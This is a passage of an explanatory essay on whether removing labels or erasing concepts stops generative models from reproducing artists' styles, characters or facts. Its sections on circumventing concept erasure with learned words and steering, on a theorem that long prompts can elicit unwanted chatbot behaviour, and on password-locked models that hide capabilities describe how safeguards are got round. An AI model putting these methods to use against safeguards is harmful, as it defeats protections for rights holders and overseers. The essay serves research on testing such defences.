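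Celebrities appeared least often, perhaps because their descriptions fit many people. The description of the actor Daniel Craig, for example, mentions short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline. If ten such features each doubled the odds, they would raise odds of one in a million only to about one in a thousand. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that some developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output.

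An illustrator's style is probably harder to reach by description than Mario but easier than Daniel Craig. Asking for thick outlines and flat colour narrows the choice, but many artists use both. The models produced recognisable content 1.7 times as often for well-known targets as for lesser-known ones, although the checking program was probably also better at recognising the well-known ones.

Film studios suing the image company Midjourney allege that its service produces their characters from prompts that barely describe them. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* cites the prompt "Superhero fight scene" from the complaint by Disney and Universal, and Georgetown Law reports that "animated toys" produced scenes from *Toy Story*. According to Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and Flash, and Midjourney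 would then turn such pictures into videos. These are allegations, and selected examples don't show how often such prompts work. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the court was still settling how Midjourney would hand over its training data.

If the examples are typical, a request for any superhero often produces a famous one, probably because a few famous characters make up a large share of all superhero pictures. Deleting their names from the captions wouldn't change that share.

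### Defences that rely on the name

He and colleagues also tested two defences. In prompt rewriting, a language model turns the user's request into a more generic description before the image model receives it. A negative prompt lists things for the image model to avoid. The table shows how many of 50 characters Playground v2.5 drew when the user asked for them by name.

| Negative prompt | User's own prompt | Rewritten prompt |
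|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30 | 17 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten associated keywords | 23 | 7 |
| The character's name | 24 | 8 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 21 | 4 |

The pictures still matched the general request, such as "cartoon mouse", about as well as before. With the strongest combination, three other image models produced only two to five characters, but the video model produced 11, down from 28. Rewriting the prompt tended to fail when the new version contained words that often appear with the character's name.

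Removing labels would make part of this defence useless, because a negative prompt containing the illustrator's name can't steer a model away from a style it never connected with that name. Keywords could replace much of the effect, since ten keywords without the name worked about as well as the name alone. But the developer would first have to work out which style a prompt was meant to produce, which He and colleagues assumed another program could do. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) tries the simpler approach of telling the model to be creative and not to infringe copyright. That presumably works only if the model can recognise what it should avoid.

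### Giving the model an example

A user who can't describe a style may still have a sample of it. Language models infer the source of a text as they read it, so a pasted passage can select a style that has no name. Several passages work better than one, and the theory by Xie and colleagues shows how the evidence adds up. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the correct concept θ* is its relative weight before the prompt multiplied by

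exp(n · r_n(θ))

where r_n(θ) is the average, per example, of the logarithm of how probable the prompt is under θ divided by how probable it is under θ*. If r_n stays below some negative number, every added example shrinks the rival's weight by at least a fixed factor.

Suppose our columnist wrote 1 in 100,000 of the training documents, with no bylines, and each pasted excerpt is ten times as probable in the columnist's prose as in other text. Then r_n is about −2.3, and the odds change as follows.

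| Excerpts in the prompt | Odds that the columnist is the source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 5 | Even | 50% |
| 6 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 7 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The factor of ten would shrink if another writer had a very similar style. If each excerpt were only twice as probable under the columnist as under an equally prolific imitator, the odds favouring the columnist over the imitator would be 128 to 1 after seven excerpts, but only 2 to 1 after one. If the two wrote identically, no number of excerpts could distinguish them, but this would matter little to the user because the output would be the same.

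Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the examples came from concepts absent from the training data, the models failed to pick up those concepts. In this setting, the examples selected something the model had already learned and didn't teach it anything new.

Larger models fit the theory less well. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later experiments in which models learned from the prompt kinds of function that were absent from their training data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires. Under this property, a model's predictions shouldn't drift, on average, as it reads its own outputs. Even in Xie and colleagues' artificial setting, reordering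 the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The formula therefore gives the likely direction of the effect but doesn't predict it precisely.

A capable model that was never trained on the columnist's work might also pick up the columnist's habits from seven excerpts, so a successful imitation needs to be compared with a control model's output too.

The problem is worse with pictures. In *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026), researchers took five pictures for each of 50 copyrighted subjects, had an image model redraw each one with a setting that controls how much of the original survives, and had a video model animate the result. This procedure could carry a character into a video even if neither model had been trained on it. The paper's benchmark also counts videos made from text alone as free of copyrighted content, although He and colleagues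 showed that a text prompt can be enough to produce a protected character. The benchmark therefore sorts videos by what the user supplied rather than by what the models had learned.

A better test would be to request something missing from the example. If a user supplies one of the illustrator's empty harbours and asks for a crowded market, the picture shows little about how the illustrator draws faces. If the model gets the faces right and a control model doesn't, the knowledge probably came from training.

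### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They were concerned with bad behaviour in chatbots, but the mathematics applies equally to a harmless style. They write the model's probability for any text as a mixture:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

Here P₋ is a component that shows the behaviour, P₊ is everything else, and α is the weight of P₋ before the user types anything. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1, for a clear case of the behaviour, to +1, for its opposite. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

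- P₋ shows the behaviour after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- Each new sentence drawn from P₋ remains distinguishable from P₊, and on average adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋.

If both hold, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

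The prompt in the proof consists of sentences drawn from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β, just as each excerpt multiplied the columnist's odds by ten.

For the columnist, α is 1 in 100,000. If each token supplies 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, as in Jerpelea's experiment, a 20-token sentence gives a β of 1 to 2. With γ at −1 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about 8 to 15 sentences for at least 95% of next sentences to be in the columnist's style. If the columnist had written only one document in a billion, the prompt would need 12 to 24 sentences. A style 10,000 times rarer therefore requires 10,000 times as many samples with repeated sampling, but only five to nine more sentences in the prompt.

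Wolf and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract a real component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave disagreeably after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted formula predicted. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times smaller for the version without chat training, so under the theory, it would need longer prompts.

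### Is the behaviour a separable component?

A non-zero probability of a behaviour can't be enough for a long prompt to bring it out, because a language model gives every possible sentence some probability, even if it never trained on the columnist. Summaries of the theorem sometimes leave out its most important assumption and require only a non-zero probability.

The mixture needs a single positive α that works for texts of every length. Suppose a model never learned the columnist's style and gives each sentence in that style a third of the probability it should. Then α can be at most 1/3 after one sentence and about 1/59,000 after ten, and this limit keeps falling toward zero, so no positive α works for every length. The theorem therefore applies only if the model can keep predicting the columnist's prose well once given enough of it, which is close to assuming that the model learned the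 style.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the mixture always exists, because one can divide a model's training text by source. That is true of the training data, but a real model only approximates the data. If the model has blended the columnist with forty similar writers, a long prompt will bring out the blend. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because a model given several disagreeable sentences may just continue in the same tone, and they had no control model that had never seen such text.

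The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so a whole essay in the style would need a version of the theorem for longer passages. And it requires a prompt that resembles the hidden component, so it helps a reader who has the columnist's essays but not someone who doesn't know what to look for.

The theorem is of little help with image models. A language model's prompt and output are both text, so a prompt can include a passage in the style as evidence for that style. A text-to-image model takes words and produces pixels, so its text prompt can't include a sample of the output. In the coloured-shapes experiments, the captions never mentioned the back shape's colour, so no word in the prompt was evidence for one colour over another. β is therefore zero, and the required prompt is infinitely long. Many image models also limit prompt length, and Hoag and colleagues kept their prompts to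 75 tokens to fit CLIP.

### What jailbreaks show

In Hoag and colleagues' test, the three strictest services refused about 80% of prompts that named the target, two to five times their refusal rates for descriptions. All 14 models, including these three, still produced recognisable protected content for more than 10% of all prompts, so blocking a name blocks only some of the ways to ask for the content. But this is weak evidence about label removal, because a model that refuses a named request has usually still learned the link between name and content that label removal tries to prevent. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its refusal training or filters should prevent) is equally weak evidence, because a model could refuse every request that names the illustrator and still draw in that style when someone asks for a lighthouse with thick outlines.

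## Learned inputs: textual inversion, steering and guidance

A text prompt can't contain an illustrator's pictures, but someone with access to an image model's internals can use sample pictures to calculate an input that nobody could type. Most tests of such inputs use models that have undergone concept erasure, and in many of them the models produced the erased styles, objects and faces again. It is harder to tell whether the input retrieved something the model had kept or helped it assemble something new.

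### Finding an artificial word from a few pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed textual inversion so that people could request things they couldn't easily describe, such as a favourite toy or an unusual mug. A text encoder starts by looking up a list of numbers, or vector, for each word or word fragment in the prompt. Textual inversion adds an artificial word and searches for a vector v that makes it stand for the example pictures:

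1. Take three to five pictures of the same object or in the same style.
2. Freeze all of the model's weights, and start v at the vector of a rough description, such as "cat".
3. Add random noise to one of the pictures, and have the model predict that noise from a neutral prompt containing the artificial word, such as "a photo of S*" or "a painting in the style of S*".
4. Adjust v slightly to reduce the error, then repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

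The search looks for the v that minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c(v))‖²

where c(v) is the encoded prompt containing the artificial word, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary training loss. Training adjusts the weights θ, while textual inversion keeps them fixed and adjusts only v.

In Gal and colleagues' tests, users could combine the artificial word with ordinary words to put the object in a new scene. Pictures made with the artificial word resembled the objects more closely than pictures made from people's descriptions of up to 30 words, but they often captured an object's general look better than its exact shape.

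If the hypothetical company published its model, a user could fit the embedding v of a new word to five of the illustrator's harbour pictures, then use that word to request a picture of a market in the same style. Fitting v doesn't require the illustrator's name, so deleting the name from the captions wouldn't directly block it. The method would fail only if no value of v made the model draw in that style.

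### Steering at two different points

Steering can use the same pictures and the same loss, but it adjusts a different part of the calculation.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Prediction it tries to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | The vector of one artificial word | ε_θ(x_t, t, c(v)) |
| Prompt-space steering | A vector added to the encoded prompt | ε_θ(x_t, t, c(y) + v) |
| Mid-network steering | A vector added to the image network's internal activity, h | ε_θ(x_t, t, c(y)), with h + v in place of h |

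An artificial word still passes through the text encoder, so it can only yield encoded prompts that the encoder can produce. Prompt-space steering removes that limit. Mid-network steering bypasses the text input, so in principle it could control a property that the model never learned to take from text.

### Adding a label with a second network

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used classifier guidance to control a model that had never received a label. They trained a separate classifier on noisy, labelled pictures to estimate p(y|x_t), the probability that noisy picture x_t belongs to class y. Bayes' rule then gives

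∇ log p(x_t|y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y|x_t)

where ∇ is the direction of change in the picture that raises a quantity fastest. The unlabelled model supplies the first term on the right, which makes the picture more plausible in general. The classifier supplies the second, which makes it look more like the requested class.

At each step, the unlabelled model predicts an average, μ, for the next, slightly cleaner picture. Guidance moves this average to

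μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y|x_t)

where Σ is the variance of the random noise at that step and s sets the strength of the push. Setting s to 1 approximately follows Bayes' rule. A larger s favours pictures that the classifier is more certain about.

Dhariwal and Nichol scored the results with FID, which measures how much a group of generated pictures differs from real ones (lower is better). Their unlabelled ImageNet model scored 26.2 without guidance and 33.0 with s at 1. At that strength, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures didn't look like that class. With s at 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, the model produced Pembroke Welsh corgis far more consistently when they were requested, and FID improved to 12.0. The same kind of model trained with labels scored 10.9 without guidance.

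This is good evidence that a model can learn the classes without labels and that a user can select them afterwards. However, FID doesn't measure how often the model drew the right breed, and strong guidance reduced the variety of the pictures. The classifier had learned from labelled pictures, so it supplied the connection between labels and pictures that the image model lacked. A user who wanted to do the same for the illustrator would need enough identified pictures to train a classifier that recognises the style in noisy images. The style is also about a hundred times rarer in the company's data than a typical class is in ImageNet.

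### Erased concepts that came back

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested learned words on seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five changed the model's weights, and the other two changed only how it generated pictures.

Across the seven methods, the models drew the right object in 9.9% of images when the prompt named it and in 57.9% when the prompt used a learned word. The original model drew it in 77.9% of images when the prompt named it. For the faces of two film actors, the rate rose from 8.2% to 67.1%, compared with 90.9% for the original. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how well pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.7, which was higher than for the original model prompted with the artist's name.

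Results varied widely around these averages. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven methods, a learned word raised the rate for French horns from 0% to 59%, but the rate for churches stayed at 0%. In the few cases where learned words failed, the model sometimes also produced poor images for unrelated prompts.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods acted much like filters on the prompt, leaving the concept available through other inputs. They also found that the original model produced Van Gogh's style when given a word learned on a model with that style erased. This result fits their conclusion, but it would also happen if the word described the style using simpler features that both models could draw.

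The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) found the same weakness in three erasure methods. The researchers erased ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often each came back. Before erasure, the model drew the object named in the prompt in 96.1% of images.

| Erasure method | Object's name | Word learned on the erased model | Word learned on the original model | Starting noise calculated from a picture |
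|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 91.1% | 41.2% | 92.9% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 90.4% | 35.7% | 94.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 56.0% | 12.4% | 94.4% |

Receler's training includes prompts designed to bring the object back, which probably explains why it resisted learned words better. Words learned on the original model did much worse than words learned on the model after erasure, so erasure had at least changed which inputs produced the object. But Weng and colleagues fitted each word to a single picture, so some of the successes may come more from features of that picture than from what the model had retained.

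This problem is worse in the last column. For that test, the team ran the denoising process backwards to find starting noise from which the model would redraw a given picture, then generated from that noise with an empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture the model works on. That is enough to encode nearly the whole picture, so a high score is weak evidence about what the model learned.

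Weng and colleagues also built a defence, IRECE, which finds the part of the picture where the object is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. It lowered the rates in the last column to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. A website's operator could use it, but anyone who downloaded the weights could leave it out.

### Which defences held

Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. In one test, the original model ran the first 10 of the 50 steps for drawing a picture, and the erased model ran the rest. The table shows how often the target appeared and how often each model still drew unrelated concepts correctly.

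| Erasure method | Target's name | Learned word | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

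STEREO, Task Vector and gradient ascent largely prevented learned words from recovering the erased concept, but they also damaged unrelated concepts the most. STEREO repeatedly searches for inputs that bring the concept back and erases it again. It did much worse when the model was given part of a picture to finish, though a partly drawn church also gives the model information about churches. Lu and colleagues didn't run this test on a model that had never seen a church.

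Another of their tests used no example pictures but added extra noise at every step, so that the model might return to the erased concept. ESD-u then produced the target in 27.7% of cases, up from 1.0%. However, the team made 24 pictures per case and kept the one that best matched the target's name. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 24 would succeed about 21% of the time, so selection could explain most of the increase.

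In October 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, aimed erasure at what the model draws instead of at the words that request it. For each picture containing the target, they made an edited copy without it, such as a realistic version of a Van Gogh painting. They then added noise to the original picture and trained the model to predict

(x_t − α_t x_ref) / σ_t

where x_t is the noisy original, x_ref the edited copy, and α_t and σ_t the amounts of picture and noise in x_t. A model that makes this prediction turns the noisy painting into the realistic copy. The team trained it to do so both with the caption and with an empty prompt, and to keep its old predictions for the edited copies.

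They compared the result with earlier methods, using a classifier with 129 styles to judge whether each output looked like a Van Gogh. In the table, "text-free inversion" means a search that works backwards from a picture without a prompt.

| Model | Van Gogh's name | Learned word | Text-free inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 8% | 60% |
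| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VisualErase also scored zero on five other recovery tests, and its general picture quality stayed close to the original model's. Text-free inversion recovered a singer's face in 6% of attempts after VisualErase, compared with 94% after STEREO. The empty-prompt training accounted for most of this resistance. Text-free inversion recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of attempts without either this training or the step that preserved old predictions, and in 2% with the empty-prompt training alone.

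The zero comes from about 50 attempts on one style, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. VisualErase could also score lower than a control model that had never seen a Van Gogh, because Xiang and colleagues trained it to turn Van Gogh paintings into realistic pictures, which the control wouldn't be expected to do. The zero therefore doesn't show that the two models are alike.

Results also vary with the target and the scoring. After ESD, a learned word recovered objects in 91.1% of Weng and colleagues' images but Van Gogh's style in only 8% of Xiang and colleagues'. The learned word was less reliable at producing Van Gogh's style even in the original model, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that ESD removes styles better than objects.

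### An audit that borrowed from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used mid-network steering to test six erasure methods on 13 concepts. They found the steering vectors by comparing prompts instead of fitting the vectors to pictures. For cats, they ran the original model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one asked for a cat and the other for a dog, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity.

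They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With it, they chose 30 features that responded to cats less strongly after erasure than in the original model. They then added the original model's values for those features to the erased model as it generated new scenes.

Erased objects returned in 21 of the 23 combinations of concept and erasure method that the team could test, characters and logos in 9 of 20, and art styles in 5 of 19. These counts are probably too favourable, because a combination counted as a success if it passed with either of two ways of choosing where to steer, and because the team had used some of the test scenes while developing the method. All five style successes were for Seurat, and some may show pointillism in general rather than his style in particular.

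The low count for styles may reflect the choice of features more than what erasure removed. A simpler vector, the average difference in activity computed without the autoencoder, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and the expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. It succeeded in an average of 37% of images across all the style tests, compared with 24% for the 30 features.

New tests gave weaker results. After UCE erased cats, steering produced them in 7 of 48 new images, and random vectors produced none. On a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, steering produced English springer spaniels in 11 of 48 images, but random vectors did so in 8. The automatic detector also counted some images with cat fur but no cat as cats. When three people checked a sample from the cat test, 10 of 20 steered images showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 images made with random vectors.

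In the main tests, vectors for the wrong concept rarely worked either, so the effect didn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But the cat vector carries information about cats from a model that can still draw them, and it can produce a cat even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the concept the erased model had kept.

### Did the model keep the concept or assemble it?

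The same doubt applies to example pictures. Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for people's own belongings, which the model had almost certainly never seen, and the method reproduced many of them well. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes, steering often produced a combination absent from the training pictures. A learned input can therefore combine familiar features, such as thick outlines and flat colour, into something the model never learned as a whole.

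Pham and colleagues trained one small model on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the second model. In Stable Diffusion, it also worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, characters with many pictures in the web collection LAION-5B, than for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who had few or none. These comparisons support the idea that inversion depends on what the model has seen. But they consist of example images without success rates, and they show worse results rather than complete failure.

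Another control is to limit the size of the learned input. Selecting a style that makes up 1 in 100,000 pictures takes about 17 bits, or 17 yes-or-no choices. An artificial word in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model can probably use only a fraction of those bits, but even one artificial word has room to describe a style as well as select it. Steering the whole encoded prompt could involve up to 77 times as many numbers.

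An ordinary word or word fragment from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 carries at most 16 bits. Two of them could be enough to select the illustrator's style, if a suitable pair existed, but could hardly describe it in detail. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts made from this vocabulary, which recovered the target in 26.8% of cases with UCE and 3.7% with STEREO. A learned word recovered it in 71.2% of cases with UCE. The 26.8% is better evidence than the 71.2% that UCE left the concept in place, because the searched prompts could carry less information from a picture. But the search tries many prompts, so some of its successes may be luck.

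Gal and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the input to one artificial word has little downside. Using two or three to describe an object reproduced it about as well, but made it harder to place in new scenes.

In Gal and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar objects also appeared convincingly in new scenes, so generating the target in a new scene doesn't show that the model had already learned it. A better test would prompt for a detail of the target that the examples don't show. If the examples show a cartoon character only from the front, a model that learned the character in training may draw the pattern on its back correctly, while a control model could do so only by chance. Such a detail is harder to find for a style, because one picture already shows much of how the artist uses line and colour.

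### Models that never had the label

The success of learned words on erased models may overstate how well they would work on models trained without the label. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion had learned to draw a church or a Van Gogh in response to text, and a learned word can reuse whatever remains of that connection. A model trained without the label may never have formed such a connection. In the coloured-shapes experiments, neither kind of steering did much better than ordinary prompts when the captions had left a property out.

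Methods that don't depend on the text input might instead work better on a model trained without the label than on an erased one. Erasure deliberately changes weights that help produce the target, while label removal doesn't limit what the model can learn from the pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol's results point in that direction, because their unlabelled model had no connection between text and pictures for guidance to restore.

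The illustrator's case probably falls between the coloured shapes and the erased models. The captions omit the name but still mention lighthouses and thick outlines, so the model has learned to produce some parts of the style from text. A direct test would fit the same kinds of learned input to three models that differ only in their training data: one trained with the pictures and the name, one with the pictures but not the name, and one with neither.

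## Light fine-tuning: recovering an ability or teaching it

Learned inputs leave a model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them, so it can bring out abilities that no input reaches, but it can also add new ones. Because light fine-tuning uses little data and trains few parameters, its success can suggest that the model already had the ability. This inference is more reliable for programming skill or the exact text of a book, which a few unrelated examples can't teach, than for art styles, where it is unsafe.

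### What a LoRA changes

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a large grid of weights, W. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, keeps W fixed and trains a small correction to it, so that W becomes

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Suppose a layer takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096. W then has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, the value used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 8. Together they have

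8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, and B turns those eight into a correction to the output. The correction depends on the input, whereas a simple steering vector adds the same shift every time.

A LoRA is much smaller than the model it modifies, but it can hold far more information than it takes to select a style. Selecting a style that makes up 1 in 100,000 pictures takes only about 17 bits. A LoRA that corrects one layer with 65,536 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about a million bits, which is about 85 times the capacity of an artificial word in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most LoRAs correct many layers, so they have plenty of capacity to describe a style that the model has never seen.

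### Thirty-two illustrations by Hollie Mengert

In 2022, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert and released the result for anyone to use. Baio (2022) reported in *Invasive Diffusion* that the training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics chip and cost less than $2. Kalu used DreamBooth, a method from Google that adjusts the model's own weights instead of training an add-on. Users could apply the style by adding "holliemengert artstyle" to a prompt.

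Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures collected from the web, which may have included some of Mengert's. If so, Kalu's fine-tuning may only have attached a new label to a style the model had already partly learned. Or the 32 pictures may have taught the model the style. The result would look the same either way, and nobody repeated the fine-tuning on a model trained without her work.

It is also unclear how much of Mengert's style the model reproduced. She thought it had picked up brush textures and some colours and shapes, but not the expressions and relatable characters that she considers central to her work. "I didn't see myself in it," she told Baio. A program that compares line and colour might have rated the same pictures as close matches, so a test of recovery has to specify which parts of a style count.

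After Baio told him that Mengert objected to the use of her name, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion". Renaming it didn't change the weights, so the old prompt should still have worked.

### The same add-on on a model without paintings

The photographs-only model that Ren and colleagues built in 2024 is close to the control that the Mengert case lacks. Add-ons restyled pictures about as well on this model as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the team estimates that Stable Diffusion's training data contained more than 191 million pictures of art.

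Training each add-on took only 1,000 steps of five pictures each, but with an average of 22 paintings per artist, training used each painting about 230 times. A tiny add-on, with a rank of 1, scored 0.29 for similarity to the artist's style, while a larger one, with a rank of 64, scored 0.21. Success with a short training run or a very small add-on therefore doesn't show that a model already had a style.

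The team also fitted an add-on to 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He found the compositions weak, but said, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly." Kenny's and Mengert's reactions aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because the artists, pictures and training methods all differed. But Kenny's recognition of himself in the results shows that a model can pick up much of a living artist's style without having seen other paintings.

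Photographs may teach a model much of what it needs to imitate an artist's style. Ren and colleagues used an approximate method to trace which training pictures most influenced particular outputs. For one picture in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, the closest matches were photographs. The model had already learned about objects, light and colour from photographs, so it only had to learn from the paintings how each artist's work differs from photographs.

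Given these results, getting a style by fine-tuning doesn't show that it was already hidden in the weights. Removing an artist's pictures before training also gives poor protection against someone who has copies of them. If the hypothetical company had removed all 2,000 of the illustrator's pictures, a user with twenty of them could probably still have produced the style by fine-tuning the model.

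Methods that add less information distinguished the two models better. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without any training, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but 0.22 on the photographs-only model. Textual inversion, which learns an artificial word from example pictures, worked with Van Gogh's paintings on Stable Diffusion but failed on the photographs-only model. Such a word may be able to describe a style, but here it apparently couldn't produce one from what the model had learned from photographs. The evidence is limited because the team showed example images for only one artist and the two models used different text encoders. It still suggests that a learned word is a better test than a LoRA of whether a model has kept a style.

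### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by hiding an ability they know a language model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming test, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like one with 1 billion unless it received the password.

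The password is like a code that replaces an artist's name in every caption. In both cases, a label exists but the tester doesn't know it. Researchers tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the locked models on correct answers without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One reason is probably that a choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model much more about the kind of answer required. One example could not teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning almost certainly recovered an ability the model already had.

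Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each area had its own password, although the separate passwords made weaker locks to begin with. Giving each group of pictures its own secret code might therefore not keep the groups separate once someone fine-tunes the model.

Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the locked models' ability. When the example answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their performance with the password. A tester with only mediocre examples could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

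The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems. It failed when the locked model produced random text, because there were no good answers to reward.

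The base rate therefore limits reinforcement learning much as it limits repeated sampling. One of the team's methods drew 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If a style appears in 1 of every 100,000 outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 27%. A program that rewards partial resemblance could help, but building it would require some knowledge of the style.

Recovering an ability is probably easier after password locking than after label removal. The locked models were trained intensively on the hidden ability and learned to connect the password with good answers. A model trained without an illustrator's name has no such connection for that name, and its training data may include few examples of the style.

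The team added most of the locks by fine-tuning a finished model, which may change it only superficially. To check this, they trained small models with 18 million parameters from scratch on a toy task, with the password in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking similar models locked later, but the number was still small. This setup is closer to label removal, which also affects the original training.

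### Facts that fine-tuning couldn't bring out

The main evidence against treating fine-tuning as a complete test comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, including facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies until the models could recite them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

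The accuracy depended on how much the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

With only one biography per person, the models could learn the answers about the first half perfectly and still fail on the second. Larger models, more training and many different fine-tuning settings, including LoRAs of several sizes, didn't solve the problem.

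To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read each fact from a model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, a simple readout predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy just after the name. Accuracy didn't reach nearly 100% until right before the employer was mentioned. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything before it in the passage, such as a particular birth date followed by a particular university. With varied and shuffled biographies, the readout predicted the employer almost perfectly from the name alone.

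The reason is similar to the one for the red triangles, where an unnamed colour became associated with a named shape. If the sentences always come in the same order, the model can predict the employer from any combination of earlier words, so predicting it barely requires connecting it with the name. When the sentences are shuffled, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer. The birth date, which directly followed the name in the unshuffled biographies, was the easiest fact to recover, at 33%.

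The model could still produce the missing facts by completing the original biography from its opening. Someone with a copy of the text could therefore have shown that the facts were stored, even though a tester who relied on questions would have concluded that they were absent.

The problem is probably less severe in commercial models, whose training data describes many people and events in varied ways. In the experiment, adding varied biographies of some people also made it easier to recover facts about the others, who still had only one biography each. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training, with one biography per person, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%.

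### Learning how to answer a request

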